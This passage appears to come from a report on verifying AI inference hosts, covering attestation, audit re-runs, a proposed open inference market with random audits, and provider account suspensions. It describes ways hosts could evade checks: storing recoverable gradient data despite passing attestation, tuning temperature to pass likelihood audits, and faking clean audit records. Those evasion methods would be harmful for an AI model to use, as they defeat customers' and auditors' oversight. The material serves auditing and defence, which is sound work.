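Google's Private AI Compute serves Google's own assistants and likewise relies on software on the user's device to do the check. In *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in September that Google plans to add memory on its servers so that an assistant can continue a task on another device. Later versions of the software will read these stored memories, so users will need to know which future releases can open them. A service without storage can mostly avoid this question.

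Businesses that want to run their own model can rent confidential virtual machines, which use the processor's hardware to keep the cloud company out of their memory. Customers have to do more of the checking themselves with these machines. Google's *Intel TDX 1.5 full report*, a review of the Intel technology behind some of them, says customers must decide whether the environment is "trustworthy enough for their workloads". A small law firm probably can't make that judgement, though a bank's security team may be able to.

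Prem, a smaller host that uses AMD processors and Nvidia chips, provides programs that check the attestation on the customer's own device, possibly in a web browser. This is better than relying on a green tick on the host's website. But if the browser downloads the checking program from the host at every visit, a dishonest host could send one that approves any attestation. A careful customer would have someone review the program and keep a copy.

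If the law firm sends its contract to a reseller, which then checks the host's attestation, the reseller can still read the contract, and the firm has to trust that the reseller did the check. To get the full benefit, the firm's own software has to check the attestation and encrypt the contract for the machine that runs the model.

### What an attestation proves

A valid attestation proves that certain measurements came from a chip whose key was certified by the chip's maker. If the chip is sound and its key is secret, the measurements match the software the machine loaded. The table applies this to questions a customer might have.

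| Claim | What an attestation adds |
|---|---|
| The server runs release 7c1e | Strong evidence, if the hardware is sound |
| The release has no faults | Nothing, though inspectors know which software to examine |
| The server keeps no copy of the text | Only as much as inspectors have established from the software and its settings |
| The advertised model gave the answer | Strong evidence, if the measurements include the weights and the developer has published their hash |
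| The bill is right | Nothing, unless the measured software also counts the tokens |
| The customer will have access tomorrow | Nothing |

Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated the problem with the third claim in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. They studied Apple Reference Image, a system for proving that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera, which sends the raw photograph to Private Cloud Compute for processing. They built a simplified imitation of the service with two server programs. Both returned the processed photograph, but one also ran a small step of AI training on it and saved part of the result.

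Both programs were on the approved list, so both passed the attestation check. They returned identical files for all 27 test photographs, but the second program had saved enough to rebuild a 64-by-64-pixel copy of each photograph.

The saved data was part of a gradient, the set of numbers that tells a training program how to adjust a model. In the simple network the researchers used, each input value x can be recovered by a division:

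x = (gradient of the weight for x) / (gradient of the bias)

The bias is a number that the network adds to its weighted inputs. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the original value. For example, if the gradients are 0.06 and 0.2, the original value was 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3. Repeating this for every value restores the small picture almost perfectly. The saved data took up about 48 kilobytes per photograph and didn't look like a picture, so an inspector searching for stored images could have overlooked it.

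Husain and Nguyen stress that their experiment isn't evidence that Apple trains on users' photographs. The method works only under narrow conditions, such as a training step on one photograph at a time. The researchers also approved the second program themselves. Apple would have to publish such a program, and outsiders might then find the extra code. The experiment shows that the phone's automatic check can't replace people who read the software. Those people also need to examine the software's settings and its permission to store or send data.

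Software can also misuse information without leaking it to the operator. *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that can see both a friend's allergy and a private conversation about his affair. Confidential processing is meant to restrict those facts to the user, but it won't stop the assistant from mentioning the affair when it writes to the friend's wife about dinner.

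Attestation could help customers check their bills more than it does now. A model host could include its token counter in the measured software and have the server sign each count. A customer could then trust the number of hidden reasoning tokens about as much as the published counting code. The customer would still need to check the rate and the entitlement separately, and attestation would not stop a host from closing an account.

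### Trust in the chip maker

Customers can't look inside a chip, so they depend on the company that designed it and certified its keys. If someone stole those keys, or if the company certified a fake chip, a server could send a convincing attestation for software it wasn't running.

When Private Cloud Compute runs on Apple's own hardware, Apple designs the chip, writes the server software, approves releases and supplies the phone that checks them. Outside researchers can catch some kinds of cheating, but the attestation gives limited assurance to a user who thinks Apple would cheat at every stage. The Google Cloud version divides trust among more companies. As Husain and Nguyen note, this may make it harder for one company to compromise the hardware alone, but users must also trust more suppliers and more low-level software.

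Hardware from an honest maker can still have flaws. Google's review of the Intel technology found vulnerabilities in the version in use in mid-2025. In February 2024 AMD disclosed two flaws in its equivalent that could let a privileged attacker read leftover data from a customer's machine or interfere with it. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* told customers that Google had already installed the fixes and that they didn't need to do anything. The customers therefore relied on AMD to disclose the flaws and on Google to fix them. If an attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, customers can refuse to use outdated machines.

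In 2025 researchers also demonstrated physical attacks that defeated the protections on such hardware. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist attacks of this kind. The operator, whom the customer may distrust, has physical access to the machines, so locked server rooms and hardware inspections are still necessary. Customers usually learn about these safeguards from an auditor.

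### Running the work again

An auditor can avoid much of this dependence on special hardware by repeating some of the host's work on a machine the auditor trusts. The host has to record each request, its settings and every output token, including the hidden reasoning. At the end of each day, the host sends the auditor a hash of all the records so that later changes can be detected. The auditor chooses a random sample to repeat only after receiving the hash.

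The auditor feeds the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model and calculates how likely the model was to choose each token. Most tokens from the real model will be fairly likely, but text from a much weaker model, or junk the host added to inflate the bill, should contain too many unlikely ones. The auditor doesn't need to reproduce the text exactly, a test that even honest hosts fail. Checking the text this way is also faster than generating a new answer, because a chip can process many tokens of an existing text at once.

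The sample can be small. Suppose 1% of a day's million records are false and the auditor recognises every false record it sees. The chance that a sample of 299 includes at least one is:

1 − 0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.95

The auditor repeats about 0.03% of the work, and the sample would be no larger for a host with a hundred million requests. The sample is less than half the number of requests that IRIS would need, at best, to catch a host that swapped 1% of its answers. In practice, the auditor would need a larger sample because it would misjudge some records, especially if the host used a compressed version of the right model.

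If the model needs 16 chips at $2 an hour each, the trusted machine costs $32 an hour, and a few hundred answers should take it less than an hour. The staff time to set up the model and investigate odd results would cost far more.

| | Attestation | Running the work again |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the check | Before the customer sends any text | Afterwards, on a sample |
| Main costs | Suitable chips, published software and experts to inspect it | A trusted machine, a copy of the model and staff |
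| Text the host must keep | None | Prompts and complete outputs |
| Main assumption | The chips and their keys are sound | The records match what customers sent and received |
| Secret copying of text | Inspectors may find it in the software | The auditor can't detect it |

The second method's weak point is its assumption about records, because a host could answer customers with a cheap model, then run the proper one to produce clean records for the auditor. To prevent this, customers have to keep their own copies of the records, or at least hashes, for the auditor to compare with the host's. For a proprietary model, the auditor could install a trusted machine in the developer's building, with no outside connection, so that the weights never leave.

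Rerunning a sample would be more useful than attestation for the disputed July bill, because the auditor could count the reasoning tokens and check that the model plausibly produced them. Attestation is more useful to a hospital that wants to keep patients' records from its host, since rerunning a query wouldn't show who else had read it.

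## A proposed peer-to-peer market with random audits and appeals

An auditor can find false answers by re-running some of a host's work, but someone still has to set the penalty. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes an Open Inference Market that sets it before each sale. People with idle graphics cards would earn money by running open-weight models for strangers. These workers could cheat by running a cheaper model than the one ordered, as some resellers already appear to do. To discourage this, the market would hold back each worker's recent earnings and take all of them if a random audit caught the worker cheating.

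### One job from quote to payment

Suppose a library wants to use someone else's graphics card to translate a public report. The library is the requester, and the card's owner is the worker. A gateway matches the two, an auditor checks some of the work, and a settler releases the money. At first, one company can fill all three of these roles.

The worker signs a quote that lists its hardware, models, opening hours and price. The gateway tests the worker with questions it already has the answers to. The library chooses the model, settings, deadline and maximum price, and agrees that an outsider may read the report.

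Before the job starts, the gateway signs a commitment. It contains the price, a hash of the model's weights, the software versions, a limit on usage and a reference to a future random number that will determine whether the job is audited. The library and the worker each keep a copy, so the gateway can't quietly change the terms.

The worker returns the translation with a signed proof of completion. The worker and the gateway then sign a receipt with a hash of the output, the usage and the amount due. If the gateway refuses to sign, the worker can use the commitment and the proof to open a dispute. The receipt goes into an append-only log, which contains no prompts or answers.

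The library now has its translation, but the worker must wait to be paid, for seven days in Lin and Zhang's example. If the job is randomly selected, an auditor re-runs it under an audit contract, a set of rules published in advance for each model. The contract covers the software, settings and acceptable hardware, the method of comparing answers, how long to keep evidence, and the steps of an appeal. An auditor who can't interpret a difference between the answers may abstain.

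A worker can appeal a guilty verdict. If the verdict stands, the worker loses its deposit and all its unpaid earnings, and the market bars that identity. Lin and Zhang don't say who should hear the appeal. If an audit contract let the gateway review its own verdicts, the worker would have much less protection than a driver who takes a parking fine to an independent adjudicator.

### Why nobody can choose the sample

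To decide whether to audit a job, a program hashes the receipt with the random number and converts the hash to a number between 0 and 1. If that number is below the audit rate, the job goes to an auditor. With an audit rate of 0.00016, a job that gets 0.00009 is audited and one that gets 0.42710 is not.

The random number comes out only after the deadline for logging the receipt. So when the worker delivers the translation, neither the worker nor the market's operator can know whether anyone will check it.

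An operator that picked the audit sample itself could protect a cheating friend by leaving out the friend's jobs without anyone noticing. If the random number were already public when the receipt was made, they could change a harmless detail of the receipt until the draw came out above the audit rate and the job escaped audit. Because the number comes after the receipt, changing the receipt only replaces one unknown draw with another.

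Anyone can repeat the calculation for every receipt in the log and see which jobs should have a verdict. The operator could keep the friend's receipt out of the log, but the job would then go to the refund or dispute process instead of counting as paid. This requires a source of random numbers that neither the operator nor the workers control.

### How many audits deter cheating

Cheating doesn't pay if, for every job:

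audit rate × detection rate × money at stake ≥ gain from cheating

The detection rate is the share of audited cheats that the auditor recognises. The money at stake is the worker's deposit plus its unpaid earnings. Lin and Zhang set the gain from cheating equal to the payment for one job. If honest work is profitable, the computing costs less than the payment, so a worker who skips the computing can't save more than the payment.

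A worker that does 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments at stake after seven days. If auditors recognise 90% of cheats and there is no deposit, the lowest audit rate that deters cheating is 1 / (0.9 × 14,000), or about 0.008%. Lin and Zhang double this for safety, to about 0.016%. At that rate, auditors re-run roughly one of the worker's jobs every three days.

| Jobs per day | Payments at stake after seven days | Audit rate | Re-runs per day |
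|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,400 | 0.16% | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 0.016% | 0.32 |
| 20,000 | 140,000 | 0.0016% | 0.32 |

A worker with ten times as many jobs has ten times as much to lose, so the auditor can check one-tenth the share of its jobs and still deter cheating. The number of re-runs per worker stays the same, so the total cost of auditing depends on the number of workers and becomes a smaller part of the market's costs as each worker does more jobs.

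New workers have little to lose, so the auditor checks them more often. It always re-runs a worker's first job, but by the hundredth job it re-runs only about 2%. The required deposit is about 11% of one payment, and a new worker needs about 16 to 26 re-runs before its withheld earnings reach their normal level. A cheat who returns under a new name has to go through this again.

Other systems require operators to put up money in advance. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's version in *EigenAI*. The operator deposits a stake and publishes an encrypted record of each answer, and anyone can challenge the answer for a fixed period. After a challenge, a committee re-runs the request in sealed computing environments and votes on whether the output is identical. A customer who distrusts a particular answer can therefore have it checked. In the Open Inference Market, an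 answer from a worker with 2,000 jobs a day would have about a 1 in 6,300 chance of being picked for a random audit, and Lin and Zhang don't say whether the customer could demand a re-run.

Many systems with stakes take only part of the stake after each offence. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that this can make cheating profitable over time. Suppose an operator has a stake of $1,000 and gains $2 from each job it cheats on. Auditors check 1% of its jobs and recognise every cheat among them, and each detected offence costs the operator 20% of its remaining stake. The expected penalty is at first 0.01 × $200 = $2 per job, which is just enough to deter cheating. After the first penalty, the stake is $800 and the expected penalty is only $1.60, so the operator gains by cheating from then on.

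Using a model, Shang and colleagues estimate that operators in three existing designs, including EigenAI, could earn roughly 1.5% to 8% more by cheating. Taking an operator's whole stake removes this advantage, but an honest operator then loses its whole stake if it is falsely accused even once. The Open Inference Market also takes the whole stake. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that they have not fully analysed how their scheme works when workers plan over many jobs.

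### The limit on false flags

Honest workers will leave the market if false accusations cost them too much. Let p be the audit rate, d the detection rate, f the false-flag rate and E the worker's unpaid earnings. Let r be the payment for a job, g the gain from cheating on it, and ε (epsilon) the share of income that an honest worker will accept losing. Leaving out the deposit, the market has to meet two conditions:

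- To deter cheats, p × d × E ≥ g.
- To keep honest workers, p × f × E ≤ ε × r.

Under the first condition, p × E must be at least g/d. Under the second, it can be at most εr/f. An audit rate that satisfies both exists only if g/d ≤ εr/f, which rearranges to:

f/d ≤ ε × r/g

If the gain equals one payment, r/g is 1 and the false-flag rate divided by the detection rate d can't exceed ε. With ε at 1% and d at 90%, the false-flag rate can't exceed 0.9%.

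An auditor that wrongly flags 1% of the honest jobs it checks would cost honest workers too much. At the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, without the safety factor, it re-runs about 0.16 jobs per worker per day, so an honest worker is falsely accused about once every 630 days. Each false accusation costs seven days' earnings, so the loss averages 7/630, or 1.1% of income. Holding earnings for 14 days would halve the number of audits needed, and with it the number of false accusations, but each would cost twice as much, so the worker would still lose 1.1%.

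The 0.9% limit also leaves out the safety factor of 2 used to calculate the 0.32 re-runs per day. Including it doubles both the audits and the false accusations, which lowers the limit to 0.45%.

The same algebra applies to other audits that carry penalties. A regulator that fines hosts for serving the wrong model can raise the fine or inspect more often, but either change increases the expected fines of honest and dishonest hosts in the same proportion. Only a more accurate test lowers the ratio of honest hosts' expected fines to dishonest hosts'. In one check, the fingerprinting program LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, which gives a ratio of about 3.2% (3/95). If this market relied only on a test with those error rates, honest workers would lose more than three times what they are assumed to accept.

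Appeals can improve the ratio too. Suppose reviewers clear nine in ten of the honest workers this test flags, and mistakenly clear one in ten of the cheats it flags. The false-flag rate falls from 3% to 0.3% and the detection rate from 95% to 85.5%, so the ratio drops to about 0.35%. The reviewers need different evidence, because repeating the same comparison on the same machine may repeat the mistake.

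### Whether a re-run is accurate enough

Rounding often makes even an honest re-run produce different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one open model, with randomness turned off, gave 80 different answers to the same request in 1,000 runs.

The Token-DiFR method allows for these differences. To choose a token, a model scores the candidates, then the software adds a random amount to each score and picks the highest. The random amounts are generated from a starting number called a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can add the same amounts. In the experiments, the auditor picked the same token as the host more than 98% of the time. When the tokens differ, the auditor measures how far the host's token scored below its own. A tiny gap is probably due to rounding, but many large gaps suggest that the host used a different model or setting.

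Karvonen and colleagues showed that a host running a compressed model can pass a re-run that checks only how likely each token was, by adjusting the temperature until the average likelihood looks normal. Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

Token-DiFR identified heavily compressed models almost perfectly from about 300 output tokens, with false flags held to 1%. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, compression of the memory in which a model stores the text it has already processed. Token-DiFR's standard score couldn't reliably detect the smallest changes for one model tested across different types of chip.

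These results are close to what the market needs, but a false-flag rate of 1% is slightly too high, and many answers are shorter than 1,000 tokens. An auditor might have to combine several of a worker's jobs before reaching a verdict, although Lin and Zhang's calculation assumes a verdict on each job. A market of home computers would also contain many types of chip. An audit contract could accept only one type, as EigenAI does for each request, but that would exclude some of the owners the market is meant to attract.

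### The operator and BeeNet

Lin and Zhang assume that workers are rational and care only about average income. A worker who urgently needs cash might value a week's unpaid earnings less than the model implies. They also assume that auditors don't collude with workers and reach verdicts before the earnings are due. Their calculation includes only the computing a worker saves by cheating, so a worker who could also sell customers' text might need a stronger deterrent.

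The operator must also pay honest workers and enforce penalties fairly. If it judges the work and keeps the forfeited earnings, it profits from a false verdict against a worker. Workers have to trust the operator until outsiders take over the checks, which Lin and Zhang plan to do in stages. Independent monitors would first watch the log, outside auditors would then judge the work, and eventually several operators would honour the same receipts and verdicts.

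BeeNet, a live service that Lin and Zhang present as an early example, is at an earlier stage than the proposed market. According to its public pages, both sides sign receipts, the operator re-runs some jobs, and workers wait seven days for their earnings. Lin and Zhang couldn't verify how it works internally.

BeeNet completed all 32 requests sent to it in October 2026. Sixteen of these, divided between two models, had randomness turned off, and the answers were identical within each model. Even if all sixteen counted as independent tests of honest work, the true mismatch rate could be as high as 17%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.9% would take about 330 tests without a mismatch. Every request also went to machines with the same hardware label, so the results are little evidence of how a network of independent owners would perform, and no evidence of how well BeeNet catches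 cheats.

BeeNet's prices may also be too low to cover an owner's electricity. An owner earns $0.056 per million output tokens. Lin and Zhang calculate that a card handling one request at a time uses $0.078 of electricity to produce them, though batching requests can reduce this to $0.005. At the higher cost, honest owners lose money and will probably leave, while a cheat who skips the computing can still profit. The gain from cheating could then reach 1.4 times the payment, which would lower the limit on false flags from 0.9% to about 0.65%, even without a safety factor.

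Lin works for a Beijing AI company and Zhang is at Tsinghua University. They invite owners to join such networks but don't say who runs BeeNet. Lin's employer may have a commercial interest in the idea, so outside measurements of error rates would be especially useful. Readers can easily check the algebra themselves.

### What an ordinary cloud provider could adopt

Signed commitments and receipts would be the easiest parts to copy. Before each job, a model host could sign a statement of the weights' hash, the numerical precision and the price. Afterwards, it could sign a receipt for the token count. A customer could show both documents to an arbitrator. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, so developers of proprietary models could sign these documents too.

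Cloud providers could also use the random draw. An accounting firm that samples 25 software changes for a SOC 2 report could choose them using a public random number released after the provider has fixed the list of changes. Outsiders can't easily re-run requests to a proprietary model, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that providers can use the method on their own traffic. That would help a provider find faults early, but customers would still have to trust its account of the results.

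Large providers would probably resist the penalty. Many already wait until the end of the month for business customers to pay, but few would risk a month's revenue on one disputed answer. A smaller penalty requires more audits. If a host refunded ten times the price of each false answer, auditors with a 90% detection rate would have to check 11% of requests to deter cheating. At a thousand times the price, they would have to check 0.11%. A well-known host also risks losing customers if an auditor catches it, which strengthens the deterrent, though it is hard to estimate by how much.

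An auditor checking confidential work needs the original text. Lin and Zhang would keep it under restricted access until the period for challenges ends, but a hospital that requires zero data retention couldn't agree to that. The hospital could instead keep its own copy and give it to the auditor only if that request was randomly selected for audit. The auditor could then check the copy against the input hash in the commitment. The hospital might still refuse to hand over its most sensitive records, and a host that could guess which ones could safely cheat on those requests.

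## Accounts suspended, throttled or cut off

In the market that Lin and Zhang propose, a worker knows in advance the penalty for a guilty verdict and that they can appeal. Customers of today's compute providers often know much less about how they could lose access. A provider can suspend an account, stop selling to a customer, or throttle the service by limiting how much the customer can use or how fast. Several recent customers got little notice or explanation when this happened to them.

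### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds 49.13%. Microsoft then cut off services to Nayara, and employees lost access to Outlook and Teams. Nayara said it had received no notice and could not access its own data, although it had paid for its licences, according to Pakistan Today's *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services* (2025). Microsoft declined to comment.

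The sanctions were public, so Nayara could guess the reason. But Nayara disputed whether the sanctions required Microsoft to suspend service, and S&P Global quoted its complaint about "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation". WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) noted that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft did have some reason for caution, because its European subsidiaries have to obey EU sanctions.

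Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under an Indian law that lets judges temporarily protect one side while a dispute goes to arbitration. The judge issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft had restored the services by the hearing on 30 July. Nayara told WorldECR that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* (Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that Nayara withdrew its petition and could return to court if it had further grievances. The judge therefore never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to stop the services.

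Microsoft confirmed that it had restored Nayara's services and said it was discussing continuity with the EU, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Those talks may have mattered as much as the lawsuit. While the services were cut off, Nayara's staff used email from the Indian company Rediff.com.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf sells a programming tool that lets users choose among several companies' AI models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.x models. In Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf said it had received less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay. It couldn't buy enough Claude capacity from other hosts to make up the shortfall, so it removed free users' direct access to Claude.

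The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports two reasons that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave for cutting access. The main reason was that OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, and Kaplan thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The other was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule, so there was no evidence of misconduct to dispute, and neither company mentioned an appeal.

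By 16 July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. The OpenAI deal had collapsed a few days earlier, and Cognition, another maker of coding tools, had bought Windsurf instead. The timing fits Kaplan's main reason, though Anthropic may also have gained capacity. When a provider ends service for commercial reasons, the customer's main protection is enough notice to find a replacement, and the week Windsurf got was too short.

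### Google Cloud and Railway

On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts software for about three million users. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) says Google did this by mistake, in an automated action that affected many customers, and contacted none of them beforehand. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) says the suspension followed suspicious activity, which Railway's report doesn't mention. Google had not publicly explained its decision when InfoQ published *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

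Railway filed an urgent complaint at 22:22 UTC and contacted its account manager at Google. Google restored access to the account seven minutes later, at 22:29, but Railway's service was not stable again until 06:14 the next morning. Disks, servers and network connections had all stopped, and each needed separate repair. A faster appeal would have helped Railway very little, but a warning or a check by a person before the suspension could have prevented the outage.

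Railway spends about $2 million a month with Google Cloud and could reach someone there at once, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again*. Railway's own users didn't have that access, and they couldn't even retrieve their database backups while Railway's control panel was offline. Railway accepted part of the blame because its network relied on software at Google to find customers' programs, including those running on Amazon's machines. It plans to use Google only as a backup.

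Google had faced the same complaint in 2018, when it suspended a system that monitored wind turbines and solar plants in eight countries. It then promised changes to prevent sudden suspensions, according to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support*.

### Appeals by web form

Smaller customers usually have to appeal through a form. On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Anthropic told Belo by email that it had broken the usage policy but did not say which rule or how, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Belo could appeal only through a Google Form. It regained access after 15 hours, and the suspension was apparently a false positive. By then its chief executive's complaint had spread widely, and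 Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the publicity had prompted the reversal.

In a similar case in November 2026, a developer called Noah lost a Google account while trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Millions of people saw the complaint, and Google restored the account within a day. Google said its anti-hijacking systems had suspended the account by mistake and that the suspension had nothing to do with AI use. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, pointed out that Noah could also contact someone at Google DeepMind directly, while most people can only use the appeal form.

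News stories about suspended accounts are a poor guide to how often providers make mistakes, because many wrongful suspensions go unreported, as do most justified removals of fraudsters. An auditor would need the full list of suspensions. Suppose a provider suspends 10,000 accounts in a year, 400 customers appeal, and the provider reinstates 100 of them. The provider could say that it reversed only 1% of its suspensions, and a critic could say that 25% of appeals succeeded. Neither figure is the error rate, because nobody reviewed the other 9,600 suspensions.

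The auditor could pick 300 of those suspensions at random and have independent reviewers examine the evidence. If they found 15 mistakes, or 5%, the host had probably suspended about 480 more customers wrongly. This works only if the host keeps the evidence behind each decision after it closes the account.

### What providers promise

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, sets out its powers in a customer agreement (2026). Google Cloud and Anthropic describe parts of their procedures on help pages, including Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*. Google stated its policy for Gemini and Antigravity after Noah's suspension.

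| Service | Grounds for suspension | Warning | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security risk, harm to other customers, possible liability or fraud, material breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | Suspension can begin as soon as AWS gives notice | None in the suspension clause |
| Google Cloud | Breach of the terms or the acceptable use policy | Email to the project's owner, but possibly none in a security emergency | Usually answered within two business days, as of December 2024 |
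| Anthropic's Claude | Repeated breaches of the usage policy, an account opened from an unsupported country, breach of the terms | Belo reported none | Web form, with no deadline for a reply |
| Google's Gemini and Antigravity | Breach of the prohibited use policies | A warning first, as the standard approach | Appeal form |

AWS can suspend a customer if it reasonably concludes that the customer's use "could be fraudulent", and the suspension clause doesn't require it to show its evidence. According to ConductAtlas, the clause was still in the version of the agreement dated 14 August 2026. AWS can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, although it promises 12 months' notice before withdrawing an important feature for all customers.

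AWS customers who dispute a bill must still pay it in full, without deducting anything they claim AWS owes them, and AWS can suspend them if they don't. A company that refused to pay for 15 million doubtful tokens could therefore lose its service before anyone recounted them. It would do better to pay under protest and ask for a refund.

Whether a customer can get its data back depends on why the contract ended. After an ordinary 30-day termination, AWS keeps the customer's data for another 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it after paying everything due. AWS makes no such promise if it terminates for a breach, to comply with the law, or because it lost a supplier's technology. A company in Nayara's position might therefore have no contractual right to collect its files. Anthropic lets people with banned Free, Pro or Max accounts log in to export their data, but those are plans for individuals.

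Compensation is limited too. AWS caps its liability at the previous 12 months' fees for the service concerned and excludes lost revenue and downtime. If a shop pays AWS $5,000 a month for that service and loses $200,000 in sales during a wrongful suspension, the cap is $60,000, and the shop might recover almost nothing unless the law overrides those limits.

Providers can also change the terms. AWS can revise its agreement by posting a new version online, and customers accept it by continuing to use the service. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) lists these revisions, so customers can check for them. In September 2026 Google Cloud widened its grounds for suspension and for extra charges, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* (2026). If Google finds "Customer Malfeasance", which includes dishonesty and attempts to get around usage limits, it can bill for the full month. A customer who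 disputes that finding then has to contest both the suspension and the charge.

### Reasons and appeals under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to explain why it has restricted or closed an account, if the reason is that the user's information is illegal or breaks the host's terms. Hosting services are those that store information supplied by users, and the Act's preamble lists cloud computing as an example. The explanation must give the facts, the rule the host relied on, whether software made the decision, and how the user can challenge it. It must reach the user by the time the restriction starts. An email like Belo's would not meet these requirements if the law applied.

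The law may not cover every model host. A chat service that stores conversations for its users looks like a hosting service, but one that processes a request and keeps nothing may not count as one. The duty to give reasons also depends on why the provider restricted the customer. Anthropic stopped selling to Windsurf because of its expected owner, and Microsoft was responding to sanctions on Nayara. Even a European customer restricted for either reason would probably not have had a right under this law to be told why.

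The Digital Services Act also provides for internal complaints and independent dispute bodies, but only for users of online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, such as social networks. According to the preamble, cloud companies don't become platforms just because a public website runs on their machines. A cloud customer may therefore receive a full statement of reasons and still have to go to court for an independent review.

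The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation has stronger rules on notice. Platforms must give a business reasons by the time a suspension takes effect and, in most cases, 30 days' notice before ending the service entirely. But the regulation protects businesses that sell to consumers through an intermediary, such as an app store. A developer might be able to use it if a store removed its AI app, but usually not if a cloud company stopped renting it chips. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as largely redundant, while keeping a few provisions until the end of 2032 because other laws refer to them.

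### Customers in the United States

US law does not generally require cloud companies to give reasons for suspending or restricting an account. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, so American companies can evidently explain unwelcome decisions on a large scale. A cloud customer's protection depends mostly on the contract, and many contracts require disputes to go to private arbitration. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individuals required arbitration for most US users unless they opted out within 30 days.

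A customer can ask a court for an emergency order, but has to show that it will probably win and that money couldn't repair the harm. The social network Parler asked for one in January 2021, after AWS suspended it over violent posts. Parler argued that it should have had 30 days to fix any breach. The judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, finding that the contract allowed immediate suspension and that Parler had not denied breaking the rules. Belo might have had a better case, since Anthropic's suspension was apparently a false positive, but Belo's accounts were back before a court was likely to hear it.

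Competition law seldom helps either. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) acknowledges that US courts are reluctant to make a company do business with a rival.

### Limits that customers may not notice

A provider can also restrict a customer without closing the account. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens a customer can use in a given time, and the provider refuses or delays anything above it. According to The Stack, Railway's founder said Google Cloud automatically lowered Railway's quota in 2023, which caused an outage, and then refused to raise it.

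In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had told Meta around March that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted. The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal projects, and other customers had less serious shortages, according to Reuters' *Google limits Meta's use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026). Reuters could not verify the FT's report, which relied on unnamed sources.

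Both companies declined to comment, and neither has said publicly whether Meta could challenge the limits. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* that Meta had used Gemini to remove scams and harmful content and was moving work to its own model, Muse Spark. The stated reason is plausible, because Google's chief executive had said publicly that a shortage of computing power was holding back the cloud business. But Google also uses Gemini in its own products, and outsiders don't know whether those products faced similar cuts.

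Limits can also rise again. When Anthropic obtained more computing power, it doubled one of Claude Code's usage limits and ended a peak-hour reduction, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. An auditor should ask for a dated history of each account's limits and the reason for each change. Customers can keep their own records of delays and refused requests, which would show when their service got worse but not whether other customers were affected.

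### A test of equal service

Besanson and Celani propose a way to find out whether a host that sells a model to its competitors treats its own products better. The host could slow its rivals' requests a little without changing the price. Some of the rivals' users would then switch to the host's product, while the rivals kept paying for the model. This could be more profitable than cutting the rivals off.

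The test would apply only where a host competes with customers who depend on it and can't easily switch, and where it can worsen their service without raising prices. An auditor would compare delays, errors and refusals for the host's own products with those for outside customers, matching the two groups by region, load, service tier and type of request. Besanson and Celani suggest flagging a gap of more than 15% over a rolling seven-day period, unless the host has documented an objective reason.

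Suppose a host sells a coding model and also runs its own coding assistant. An auditor collects a week of comparable requests:

| Measure | Host's assistant | Outside customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time within which 50% of answers arrive | 1.00 seconds | 1.05 seconds | 5% |
| Time within which 95% arrive | 4.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 22.5% |
| Time within which 99% arrive | 9.0 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 20% |
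| Requests refused | 0.40% | 0.44% | 10% |

The 95% and 99% figures exceed the threshold, which for the 95% figure is 4.0 × 1.15 = 4.6 seconds. An average could have hidden the problem, because most outside requests are nearly as fast as the host's own. The slowest requests matter to a programmer who waits for hundreds of answers a day.

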